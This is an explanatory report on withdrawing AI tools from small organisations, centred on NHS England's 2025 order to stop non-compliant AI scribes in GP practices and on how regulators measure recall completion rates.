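# Recalling AI tools already in use across thousands of small organisations

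## What it means to recall an AI tool, and who has to act

Recalling an AI tool means ending the use of a product that people already rely on. Companies sometimes do this voluntarily. Meta took down Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after launching it in November 2022. Sometimes an authority forces the decision. Italy's data protection authority intervened against ChatGPT in 2023, and its maker OpenAI blocked the service in Italy until it had met the authority's demands. In both cases one company ran the website and could close it. A tool is harder to stop when thousands of clinics, care homes, schools and charities use it inside other companies' products. The official who issues a withdrawal order, the company that can disable the tool and the person who uses it may never have dealt with one another. A withdrawal order here means any official instruction to stop supplying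 or using a tool, whatever its legal form.

### The chain behind one surgery

In a hypothetical example, a doctors' surgery in Surrey, in the south of England, uses Accurx Scribe, an AI scribe that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. One morning the health service emails the practice manager an instruction to stop using it. The suppliers in this example are real, and they publish enough about one another to show which companies are involved in providing the tool.

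Accurx sells the scribe under its own name, but a Swedish company, Tandem Health, makes it. Davies's *Privacy and Security*, a page on Accurx's website, lists Tandem as a sub-processor (a company that handles personal data on a supplier's behalf) and adds that Tandem uses ElevenLabs, a speech technology company, to transcribe the audio. Tandem Health's own *Sub-Processors* lists Microsoft Azure as the supplier of both cloud infrastructure and "AI models". Neither list names a model, so if a government ordered a particular language model offline, the practice manager could not tell from them whether the surgery's scribe depended on it.

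| Role | In this example | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the underlying model | ElevenLabs for speech; unnamed for text | Every product that calls the model on its servers |
| Cloud platform: hosts models and software | Microsoft Azure | One customer's access, or one model version |
| Vendor: makes and sells the tool | Tandem Health | The scribe, for all its customers |
| Reseller: sells it on under another name | Accurx | The scribe inside Accurx's software |
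| Deployer: uses the tool in its work | The surgery | Use that it has approved |
| Worker | The doctor | The doctor's own use |

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that one firm can fill several of these roles. Resale under a new name is also common enough to matter. X-on Health, a telephone supplier to more than 3,500 surgeries, offers a scribe from TORTUS as "Surgery Intellect", according to Clinical Services Journal's *Strategic partnership announced to expand deployment of AI*. A receptionist who knows the product as Surgery Intellect could easily miss a notice that mentioned only TORTUS.

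*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of the supply chain behind an AI tool. Users know best what they use the tool for, but may not know about faults that people earlier in the chain have found. Outside researchers lack a complete picture too. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They warn that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around the large model providers, which are at the opposite end of the chain from a small user such as a surgery.

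Failures in AI models reach downstream users more reliably than information does. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a model update that cascades into countless downstream products, and removing a model affects those products in the same way. When Anthropic scheduled two Claude models for retirement in June 2026, the automation company Make had to warn its customers, in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, that anything they had built on those models would fail unless they chose a replacement.

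### Six measures with overlapping names

The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes recall from withdrawal, two measures that people confuse in everyday speech. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a recall as "any measure aiming to achieve" one of three results for a system already "made available to deployers": its "return to the provider", its "taking out of service", or "disabling the use" of it. Withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market". The Commission's original 2021 proposal mentioned only return to the provider, which suits physical products better than websites, and the other two results were added later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other points of Article 3 but neither of these definitions.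 The Act does not bind English surgeries, but the distinction applies anywhere. A market withdrawal, the Act's "withdrawal", stops new surgeries from signing up but lets the one in Surrey keep using the tool, whereas a recall applies to the Surrey surgery too.

American usage differs enough to cause mistakes. For medical devices, the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a "market withdrawal" as a firm's removal or correction of a product over a minor violation or no violation. Under the FDA's terms, a "recall" can be a repair made on the spot, after which the device stays in use. A software fix for a dangerous fault could therefore be a recall in the United States but not under the EU definition, because nothing was returned, retired or disabled.

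One way to carry out a recall is central switch-off, in which the supplier disables the tool remotely, with no action by the user. A capability restriction is milder because the model stays available and the supplier blocks only some of what it can do. For example, an AI scribe might still transcribe but no longer suggest diagnostic codes. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four versions of these measures for cloud platforms: limiting the rate of use, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and shutting down the platform.

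A rollback replaces the current version of a model or tool with an earlier or different one. This is usually more complicated than pressing "undo". *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for drug sales forecasting software, requires the operator to keep the old model together with the matching data definitions and calibration, since the model file alone does not reproduce the earlier service. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that the operator has tested beforehand. Some effects cannot be reversed if the software has written to outside systems, and the paper advises identifying those effects before switching on the new version.

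Deprecation is a supplier's planned and announced retirement of a version. The word misleads people outside the software trade because a deprecated model still works. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy, new customers can no longer get a deprecated model, but existing users keep it until the retirement date, so for that period deprecation amounts to a market withdrawal. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy allows as little as two weeks' notice for preview models and earlier retirement for safety or compliance reasons. It also lets some developers arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so a model that is "shut down" for most customers can still be running for a few. An authority that wants use to end on a given day should not accept deprecation as evidence that it will.

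### Three forms of supply

Which of these measures a supplier can carry out depends on where the software runs.

Accurx Scribe is a hosted service, which means it runs on suppliers' computers and the surgery connects to it over the internet. According to its entry on the British government's Digital Marketplace, a catalogue for public buyers, the service needs access to web addresses belonging to both Accurx and Tandem. Presumably either company can stop the service by refusing the connection, and whoever manages the surgery's network can do so by blocking the addresses.

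Installed software that updates itself runs on the user's own machine but contacts the supplier for new versions. The supplier can send an update that repairs or disables the software, but this works only on machines that are online and accept updates. A laptop that is switched off keeps the old version until somebody turns it on.

With a local copy, the model and the program run on equipment the customer controls and need nothing from the supplier. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose files are published (known as open weights), and some vendors sell local installation as an option. Omi Health's *Omi Scribe Cloud* (2026) page distinguishes the company's managed cloud scribe from self-hosted installations, where the customer selects and controls the infrastructure. Only the customer can reliably stop a local copy. EU legislators made some allowance for this difference in the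 2026 amendments. In explaining a new ban on AI-generated intimate images, they mention providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface, and they want corrective measures to take account of how a provider released its system, including whether it was released as open source.

A recall order that names only a product can cover some copies that the vendor can switch off in minutes and others that it cannot reach, so the authority has to ask which copies the vendor can switch off.

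### Four cases that strain the definitions

Vendors often change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. They have little choice, since Anthropic reports in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* that it has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. Vendors change other components too. In early 2025, Tandem Health's *Tandem Data Processing Overview* (2025) listed Microsoft Azure as the only sub-processor of sensitive data; the company's current list includes ElevenLabs for transcription. Even developers can lose track of such changes. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether a general model name would still work after the dated version behind it was shut down, and which model it would then point to.

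If the order applies to the model, the vendor can comply by replacing it, which is a rollback, and the surgery may never notice. If the order applies to the product, the same replacement may fix the fault but still leave the surgery in breach. The AI Act's test for such changes, "substantial modification", covers only those that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. Accurx promises 30 days' notice of a new or replacement sub-processor, but this refers to companies, so a newer model from the same company would not trigger it. A workable order has to identify the product and, where the fault lies in the model, the model version.

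Disabling a scribe does not remove the notes it has already produced. According to Accurx's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template*, the company deletes audio after transcribing it and most transcripts and drafts after 30 days, but notes that a clinician saves to the patient's record remain there permanently. Under the EU definition, the recall is over once nobody can use the tool. The surgery may still hold months of notes from a faulty product, and the transcripts that could have exposed errors in the older ones have probably been deleted. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the term "data debris" for outputs that enter an organisation's records as if they were accurate and continue to shape decisions. His best-documented case is the Dutch tax authority's fraud-scoring system, in use from 2013 to 2019. Officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and by 2021 fewer than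 half of the recognised victims had received redress. The case is good evidence that harm can outlast a system, but it is little help in estimating how many errors scribe notes contain, because a clinician is supposed to check each draft. Correcting the records is a separate task from recall, so an order meant to cover both must specify both.

A doctor who pastes a referral letter into a personal ChatGPT account is an example of unofficial use, meaning use by staff that the organisation has not approved or does not know of. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, but writing a referral is professional work whoever pays for the account. It is less clear whether the deployer is the doctor or the surgery, because a deployer uses a system "under its authority" and the surgery never authorised this use. In practice the order goes to the surgery, which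 may not know that the account exists. To OpenAI, the doctor is one of a billion consumers, and shutting ChatGPT down for all of them would be far out of proportion to a problem with referral letters. That leaves a rule about conduct, which the doctor has to hear of and follow.

A local copy keeps running after its supplier has closed every server. It could still count as recalled under the Act, which defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" a result. A supplier that writes to every customer with instructions to delete the software has arguably carried out a recall, even if nobody opens the letter. Two other terms describe a recall's effect. The completion rate is the share of affected units or users for which someone carried out the recall action. Residual use is any use that continues after the order has taken effect.

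### Why small organisations are different

Large hospitals employ people to keep track of their software, but in a surgery, care home or village school this often falls to a manager with many other duties. In Surrey, the data protection officer who serves most of the area's surgeries reviewed the scribe in September 2025, in Surrey Heartlands ICB's *GP Practice Data Protection Officer Advice Note* (an ICB, or integrated care board, is a regional NHS body). The officer had not seen the contract, told practices to check it themselves, and limited the advice to the version under review. A practice manager accepted the advice. Practices also tend to handle the safety paperwork. Accurx tells customers that someone at the surgery completes the mandatory clinical risk assessment far more often than a regional body does it for them.

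The usual records of a purchase may also be missing. In its launch announcement, Accurx (2025) planned to roll the scribe out as a new feature to the 98% of general practices that already used its software. An authorised member of staff accepts the data processing agreement on a page that appears when the microphone button is clicked. *Accurx Scribe*, a trainee GP's account of the launch (Dawood, 2025), describes a free trial until August, with no information on the price afterwards. A free trial produces no invoice, so an authority that searched accounts for users would miss those on the trial.

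No single head office can decide for every practice, because each largely chooses its own tools. According to North East London ICB's *AI Scribes for Primary Care*, 42 practices were piloting a scribe called Heidi, while others had been offered a pilot of Accurx's. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) reports that some ICBs forbid all AI use while others encourage piloting, and that GPs often choose tools through colleagues' recommendations or direct marketing.

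The survey behind that report gives the best available measure of what an official list would miss. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 28% of the 2,108 British GPs who answered in 2025 used AI in their clinical practice. Thirteen per cent used only tools their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. So more than half of the GPs who used AI had at least one tool from outside their practice. The exact shares are uncertain, because respondents to a professional body's survey may be keener on AI than their colleagues, and adoption has probably grown since. Accurx says its scribe is now live in over half of GP practices. The company could switch it off in all of them, but it could not switch off the tools that doctors found on their own.

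## The NHS order to stop using non-compliant AI scribes

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, at first encouraged the use of AI scribes. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, published on 27 April 2025, advised technology leaders in NHS organisations. A companion overview for boards, *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, described a "widespread opportunity" and a programme to help every care setting adopt "assured, standardised services". But Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI.

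Local medical committees (LMCs), which represent GPs in each area, explained the conditions to practices. According to Wessex LMCs' *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), a practice had to assess the risks to patients' data. It also had to complete a safety case under DCB0160, the NHS standard for organisations that deploy health software, and make sure the supplier had met DCB0129, the equivalent standard for manufacturers. Wessex LMCs expected most scribes to count as medical devices.

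### The letter of 9 June 2025

Six weeks after the guidance, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, sent a "priority notification" about scribes that did not meet NHS standards. He told NHS bodies to immediately "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers of such products, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025), a report in a journal for health managers. Liability for using one would fall on "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or individual clinicians" (a trust runs hospitals or other large services).

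Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* gives the fullest account of the order's contents. It lists three immediate actions for NHS bodies. They had to drop non-compliant suppliers, stop introducing or using any scribe that fell short of the standards, and contact their ICB and regional team for assurance. Dropping a supplier resembles a market withdrawal, but Price-Forbes was also asking for a recall, because NHS bodies had to stop using scribes they already had.

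The notification apparently named no products. Essex LMC's account contains no list of banned scribes, no duty to report back to NHS England, and no instruction to suppliers to disable anything. It also gives no date by which use had to end, only the word "immediate". The summary that SSLMCs, the local medical committees for Surrey and Sussex, published for their practices omits the same items. NHS England could not have switched off the hosted scribes itself, because the vendors control them. Compliance therefore depended on each organisation reading the notification, deciding whether it applied to the scribe in use, and acting on it.

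Press and research accounts differ on how firm the instruction was. HSJ described an order, while Digital Health News' *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) described a letter "advising caution". *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) says staff had to immediately stop using tools that lacked registration as a Class I medical device, which is only one of the standards Essex LMC lists. A GP who heard about the letter second-hand could have believed any of these versions.

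The health secretary, Wes Streeting, was also enthusiastic about the technology. On 12 June, three days after the letter, he told a conference that some clinicians were "getting ahead of the game" by using ambient AI before their practice or trust had caught up. Digital Health News reported that he did not encourage this but took it as a sign that clinicians were "crying out for" AI.

### What a practice had to find out

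The practice manager in Surrey could not tell whether the order applied to the surgery's scribe without first checking the scribe's compliance, which was a long job. Essex LMC's list of requirements includes a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form (DTAC, the NHS checklist for digital products), a security certificate, independent penetration testing, a named clinical safety officer, local approval of the data protection assessment, integration with NHS record systems and evidence of benefit in the relevant NHS setting. A scribe that summarised medical information also had to be a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category. One that produced diagnoses, management plans, referrals or calculations had to be at least Class IIa.

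The supplier had much of this information, so Essex LMC drafted a letter for practices to send, asking how long the supplier kept recordings, whether it used patient data to train its AI, and whether its NHS assurance documents covered every function of the product. The draft asks for an answer "within [X] weeks". Although the order was to stop using non-compliant scribes immediately, a practice might wait several weeks for a reply, and had to decide for itself whether to keep using its scribe in the meantime.

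Other requirements called for expertise that small practices rarely have. SSLMCs said it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer, and recommended asking the ICB to fund and train a GP to do the work for several practices. Practitioner-level training cost £475 and places were scarce. The letter directed practices to their ICB for assurance, but SSLMCs warned that many ICBs could not yet provide it consistently, and that practices remained responsible when their ICB could not. Essex LMC added that access to suppliers that appeared compliant was uneven between the two main GP record systems, because NHS digital teams had been slow to approve some suppliers' connections.

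In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) argue that the letter revealed that many clinicians did not know their legal duties when using digital tools, and that services outside hospitals often lack the resources to meet them. Both work for a consultancy that sells compliance services, so they stand to gain if the problem looks large, but their argument is supported by the two LMCs' descriptions of what practices lacked.

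The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body and trade union, gave practices the simpler rule of pausing their use of scribes if they were "in any doubt whatsoever". It also reminded them that they still had to check a scribe that came bundled with other widely used software, which would have included Accurx's. By October, Essex LMC's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing Products* (2025) was reporting the BMA's position as a pause until the risks were better known. A practice that followed this advice might stop using a scribe that NHS England allowed.

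Vendors' own statements were hard to rely on. T-Pro, which sells a scribe to NHS organisations, published a point-by-point response saying it met or exceeded all the core and enhanced requirements. In the same response, T-Pro said it was still going through Class I registration, which the letter required for any scribe that summarised consultations. A busy manager could easily have read only the first claim and filed the page as proof of compliance.

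The public register kept by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, was little help in checking device status, even though it had made this look like the easiest requirement to check. Between 1 and 15 November 2025, five months after the letter, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of the market, identified 118 products on sale as AI scribes for healthcare. Only nine explicitly claimed to be Class I devices, and only six of those could be found with confidence on the register, under the same company name or a clearly linked one. Data protection statements were common (88 products had one), but supporting documents were rare.

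These figures do not mean that 95% of the scribes in use broke the rules, because the review counted products, including some unavailable to British users, and a few products account for most of the use. A supplier might also have registered its scribe without saying so publicly. But practice managers had to work from the same public information as the reviewers, and for 109 of the 118 products that information included no claim of device status to check. Even a confirmed entry did not show that a Class I device had been independently certified, because manufacturers certify those devices themselves and independent certification begins at Class IIa.

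NHS England's knowledge of the market had gaps too. For its report on the South East region, *AI in General Practice* (2025), a contractor surveyed all 46 known suppliers of AI to general practice in mid-2025, and 60% replied.

### A list of suppliers, then a change in the rules

NHS England then set out to list the suppliers that did meet its standards. In *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, a notice dated 29 October 2025, it told suppliers that they would need Class I status and a current DTAC assessment to join. The registry opened on 16 January 2026, seven months after the letter, according to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

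The first version listed 19 suppliers, including Accurx, Tandem, TORTUS, X-on Health and Heidi Health, according to Pulse's *GPs urged to use NHSE-listed AI transcription tools in patient consultations*. The market review had found only nine products claiming Class I status two months earlier, so either several suppliers had registered quickly or some had already held the status without mentioning it.

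The registry let practices look up a scribe by name instead of doing much of the investigation themselves, but the name could be hard to recognise. The list in Pulse included "Aprobrium", and a reader commented that Lexacom, a scribe heavily marketed to GPs, was missing. Another reader explained that Aprobrium was Lexacom, and that NHS England's own page gave both names.

The registry did not settle which scribes a practice had to stop using. A supplier might be absent because its product was unsafe, because it had not applied, or because its application was still in progress. When Pulse asked whether practices could buy only from listed suppliers, NHS England said the final decision lay with the local NHS organisation. The registry did not change who was liable. The list has since grown to 30 suppliers, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* still places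 "all assurance and decision-making" with local organisations. Meanwhile, official policy had moved towards faster adoption. A presentation by Chueng in *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* quotes a requirement that all ICBs support GP practices and other primary care providers in deploying scribes in 2026/27.

The device requirement then changed on 29 July 2026, when the regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), under which many ordinary scribes are not medical devices. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. A scribe falls outside the device rules if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft a letter from existing information, or suggest clinical codes for conditions mentioned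 aloud, with a clinician reviewing the result. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without a clinician's confirmation.

Marketing alone can make a scribe a medical device. The MHRA describes two functionally identical scribes that only summarise the conversation. It counts just one as a device, because the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer that a product is not for diagnosis does not exempt it if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

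The June 2025 letter had required Class I status for any scribe that summarised medical information. A scribe that only summarised and failed this requirement in 2025 could therefore satisfy the device rules a year later with the same software. HSJ (2026), which reported the plan a month before publication, called it a major departure from NHS England's policy over the previous year. The other June requirements did not depend on device status, so practices still needed a safety case and a data protection assessment. But practices that had given up a scribe only because it lacked Class I registration had followed a requirement that the responsible regulator ultimately did not apply to such products.

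NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter about the change signed jointly with the MHRA's chief executive on the day of publication, is addressed to trusts, ICBs and NHS England's regional directors, not directly to practices. It says that the registry remains available and that NHS organisations remain responsible for safe deployment, but it does not mention the June 2025 notification. Nobody seems to have formally ended that order. RCGP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still lists the notification as current guidance without noting what has changed since, although the list has entries as recent as October 2026.

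### How many GPs stopped

The best evidence on what GPs did comes from *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 598 GPs between 11 September and 7 October 2025, three to four months after the letter. 240 (40%) were using a scribe, 136 (23%) had used one and stopped, and 222 had never used one. The paper misprints the number of past users as 236 in places, but only 136 makes the three groups add up to 598.

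GPs named 34 different scribes. 63% of current users and 70% of past users had chosen theirs on a colleague's recommendation. Derksen and colleagues asked past users why they had stopped, and allowed more than one answer.

| Reason for stopping | Past users (of 136) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of practice support | 44 | 32.4% |
| Medicolegal and liability issues | 38 | 27.9% |
| Scribe no longer available | 24 | 17.6% |
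| Concerns about using scribes | 20 | 14.7% |
| High costs | 20 | 14.7% |
| Lack of perceived benefits | 13 | 9.6% |
| Official communication asking them to stop | 12 | 8.8% |
| Negative media reports | 5 | 3.7% |
| Other | 17 | 12.5% |

These twelve people were 3.2% of the 376 who had ever used a scribe. Twice as many stopped because the product was no longer available, but the survey did not record whether a vendor had withdrawn it, a practice had blocked it or a free trial had run out. Of the past users, 65% intended to use a scribe again and 6% had ruled it out.

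About 3% of GPs stopped using non-compliant AI scribes after NHS England's letter told them to. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that the letter failed.

The letter allowed compliant scribes, but Derksen and colleagues did not record whether anyone's scribe was compliant. Heidi, which 53% of current users named, and Accurx Scribe, which 32% named, both come from suppliers that joined the registry the following January. Many of the 240 may therefore have been using a permitted product, but for their use to be compliant, the practice also had to complete its own paperwork. At most 40% of current users said they had chosen a scribe because their practice or a regional body commissioned it. Some of the others may have obtained approval afterwards, but it seems unlikely that all did. A minority named products whose makers were not among the first 19 suppliers, such as Abridge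 (14 current users) and DeepScribe (13). There was probably a good deal of non-compliant use in autumn 2025, but the survey cannot measure it.

Timing is another difficulty. Past users had stopped an average of 6.6 months before the survey, or around March 2025, which was before both the April guidance and the later letter. The standard deviation was 9.1 months, so some people had stopped long before then and many others could have stopped after June. Anyone who stopped in 2024 could not have been obeying Price-Forbes, but is still counted in the denominator of the 3.2% figure. The denominator also includes people who started after the letter, and GPs in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where NHS England has no authority (88% of the whole sample worked in England).

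The reasons overlap too. Price-Forbes had warned that liability would fall on practices and individual clinicians, and 38 past users cited liability. If a practice manager read the letter and withdrew support for the scribe, the GP might well have ticked "lack of practice support" without seeing the letter. One reason recorded under "other" was a practice's decision to pause its use of scribes. Between 38 and 50 people cited liability or an official request, depending on how many ticked both, which is 10% to 13% of those who had ever used a scribe. Adding lack of practice support raises the maximum to 94 people, or 25%. These higher figures surely overstate the letter's effect, because GPs worried about liability before June and some of these people had already stopped using scribes by then. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which answers are counted.

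The large share who planned to return is equally ambiguous. These GPs may not have taken the risks seriously, or they may have paused until they could get a compliant product, as NHS England wanted.

The letter may also have deterred some people from starting to use AI scribes. HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off* reports that a trust abandoned a planned trial of a major US supplier's scribe after concerns about NHS England's accreditation requirements. A GP practice that made the same decision would not appear in the survey's list of reasons for stopping.

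Finally, nobody has a comparable measure of scribe use from just before the letter. The other large survey, by Blease and colleagues, ran from 7 to 27 August 2025, also after the letter. It found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using a scribe and another 39% intended to start. Derksen and colleagues found 40% using one, more likely because the two surveys reached different people than because use almost tripled within weeks of an order to stop. Blease and colleagues recruited through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors. Derksen and colleagues paid GPs £20 each through a market research company, and their sample was younger and more male than the profession. Weighting by sex and role moved their estimate only from 40% to 43%, but it could not correct for any greater interest in technology among the respondents.

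A rough calculation supports the lower figure. In the RCGP and Nuffield Trust's survey, 28% of GPs used any AI, and 57% of the AI users who specified a use named documentation and note-taking. Multiplying the two gives about 16%. All three surveys relied on volunteers, so this agreement is weak evidence.

The surveys show that scribes remained in wide use after the letter and that few of the GPs who had stopped gave an official request as a reason, but not how many people the letter should have stopped. To work that out and calculate a completion rate, NHS England would have needed a count of practices using a non-compliant scribe on 9 June 2025, which the notification apparently asked nobody to supply. When North East London's ICB later asked practices which digital tools they used, Ashraf's *NEL ICB Digital Tools Survey* assured them that the aim was "not monitoring or enforcement". That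 was probably a sensible way to get honest answers, but it also meant that a practice could report a non-compliant scribe and carry on using it.

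## How to tell whether a recall worked

A count of practices using non-compliant scribes would have given NHS England a starting point for judging whether its letter worked, but NHS England would still have needed to define success. *Recall Effectiveness*, a page from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), lists the aims of reducing the hazard, notifying consumers and encouraging them to act. A recall can achieve one of these and fail at another, for example if every consumer reads the notice but carries on as before.

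The completion rate and residual use measure how many users stopped and how many did not, but not how long stopping took. Exposure includes this delay because it multiplies the number of users by the days they keep using the product. Suppose 100 clinics use a faulty tool and all of them stop after 60 days. The completion rate is 100% and the exposure is 6,000 clinic-days. If 90 clinics stop after one day and ten never stop, the completion rate is 90%, but the exposure over the same 60 days is 690 clinic-days.

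### Choosing the denominator

A completion rate depends heavily on which organisations it is measured against. In an invented example, 8,000 organisations have signed up for an AI scribe since its launch, and 5,000 still use it on the day of a withdrawal order. The vendor contacts 4,000 of those 5,000, and 1,176 stop using it. The completion rate is then 15% of all organisations that signed up, 24% of those using the scribe on the day of the order, or 29% of those contacted.

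| Denominator | Organisations | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ever signed up (units sold) | 8,000 | 14.7% |
| Using it on the day of the order (units still in use) | 5,000 | 23.5% |
| Contacted | 4,000 | 29.4% |

The second row matters most for safety. The third row leaves out 1,000 organisations that never received the notice and are probably still using the scribe. A vendor could manipulate the first row by counting the 3,000 organisations that had already left as successes and reporting 52.2%.

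The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, tries to estimate how many recalled vehicles are still in use. *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (NHTSA, 2025) divides the number of vehicles repaired, or inspected and found not to need repair, by the number recalled minus those exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. The subtraction is reasonable, since a scrapped car can't hurt anyone, but it can change the result a great deal. In the recalls of Takata airbags, the largest in US history, up to 30% of vehicles counted as unreachable, according to *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (NHTSA, 2026). If a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 500 and subtracts 300, its completion rate rises from 50% to 71%. NHTSA cannot verify the repairs or the subtractions that manufacturers report.

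### Success as a product of stages

In a report to Congress, CPSC describes a recall announcement as only the first step in a complex series of events before consumers comply. For an AI tool in a small organisation, there are at least four stages. The organisation has to be on the notification list, and someone there has to read the notice. That person has to recognise the product, which may have a different name on the screen, and then everyone has to stop using it.

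The completion rate is the four shares multiplied together, because each stage applies only to the organisations that passed the one before. The shares below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for an AI tool.

| Stage | Share that pass | Organisations left |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool | – | 5,000 |
| Listed | 80% | 4,000 |
| Notice read | 70% | 2,800 |
| Product recognised | 60% | 1,680 |
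| Use stopped | 70% | 1,176 |

Most of the organisations that reach each stage pass it, yet only 1,176 of the original 5,000 (23.5%) stop using the tool. If they stop on day 10 of a 30-day period, they contribute 11,760 organisation-days of use. The other 3,824 continue for all 30 days and contribute 114,720, for a total exposure of 126,480 organisation-days. Without the order, the total would have been 150,000, so the order prevents about 16% of the exposure.

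A central switch-off bypasses all four stages. If it takes effect after day 1 and misses 5% of organisations, 4,750 organisations are exposed for one day each and the 250 it misses are exposed for 30 days each. The total exposure is 12,250 organisation-days, 92% less than without an order.

The next table can help an authority that has to rely on notices decide which stage to improve first. It shows the effect of raising one stage to 100% and leaving the others unchanged.

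| Stage raised to 100% | Organisations that stop | Completion rate | Exposure over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,176 | 23.5% | 126,480 |
| Listed | 1,470 | 29.4% | 120,600 |
| Notice read | 1,680 | 33.6% | 116,400 |
| Product recognised | 1,960 | 39.2% | 110,800 |
| Use stopped | 1,680 | 33.6% | 116,400 |

Even a modest improvement helps most at the weakest stage. Raising the recognition rate by ten percentage points would get another 196 organisations to stop using the tool, compared with 147 for the same increase at the listing stage. Improving only one stage cannot bring the completion rate to 40%, but raising all four to 90% would bring it to about 66%. Speed also matters. If every organisation complied, but only on day 10, the exposure would be 50,000 organisation-days, four times that of the imperfect switch-off.

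These gains are probably overestimated. Organisations missing from the list may also be the ones that ignore official email, so adding them would help less than calculated. The example also gives a practice with one doctor the same weight as a practice with twenty, and assumes that everyone in an organisation stops using the tool at the same time. An authority would have to count individual users to correct for this.

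### What regulators have measured

Vehicle recalls have some of the best statistics. US manufacturers have to write to every registered owner and report the number of repairs quarterly for two years, then annually for three. NHTSA's latest average completion rate is 65.8%, for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 and had at least five quarters of reports. So about a third of the vehicles remained unrepaired more than a year after repairs began, even though the repair was free.

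Recalls of older vehicles have much lower completion rates. For recalls by all light-vehicle manufacturers between 2018 and 2022, NHTSA calculates a completion rate of 84.1% where the oldest vehicle was up to three years old, 62.6% where it was four to nine, and 34.2% where it was ten or more. Owners of new cars return to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer has their contact details. Older cars change hands, and their owners move house. NHTSA reports that one manufacturer found around 45% of owners with an outstanding recall might not have been receiving its notices.

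Waiting for a repair also seems to reduce compliance. The completion rate was roughly 67% when the manufacturer told owners within 60 days that a repair was available, and roughly 45% when that took a year or more. These are correlations, and recalls that lack parts may differ in other ways. NHTSA built a statistical model using the vehicle's age, the manufacturer and the delay, but it predicted the completion rate to within ten percentage points for only 61% of recalls. In its *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* (2025), NHTSA reports rates from 0% to 100% after eight quarters, and warns readers not to compare recalls or manufacturers with one another.

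Recalls of household products do much worse once the products have reached people's homes. In CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), Carol Cave, a deputy director at the commission, presents an analysis of 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Companies had repaired, replaced or refunded about 65% of all the recalled products, including those still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, but only about 6% of those with consumers. If both averages give every product equal weight, more than 60% of the recalled products must never have reached consumers. The 65% therefore mostly measures how well companies clear their own warehouses and shelves.

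The 6% almost certainly understates how many people stopped using the products. Parents who hear that a cheap toy has been recalled may simply throw it away. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, points out that the correction rate then counts the toy as uncorrected, although the hazard is gone. CPSC found a rate of 4% for products costing under $20 and about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. The rate can also overstate corrections, because CPSC counts requests for repair kits without knowing how many people installed them. Large recalls can also distort the averages. One recall of about 1.6 million products lowered the rate for goods priced between $1,000 and $4,999 from about 33% to 15%.

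British case studies show that recalls can achieve high return rates when the seller can trace its customers. *Historical Product Recall Case Study Research* (2021), by the research company Kantar for the government, reports a 95% return rate for a small electrical item that posed a fire risk, around 98% for a tumble dryer and over 99% for a truck. The retailer of the small item emailed all its customers and paid for advertisements on social media. Kantar chose these recalls because experts considered them effective, so they do not show the average British return rate. The same experts complained that the British system had no definition of success. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that consumer response rates remain low in most jurisdictions.

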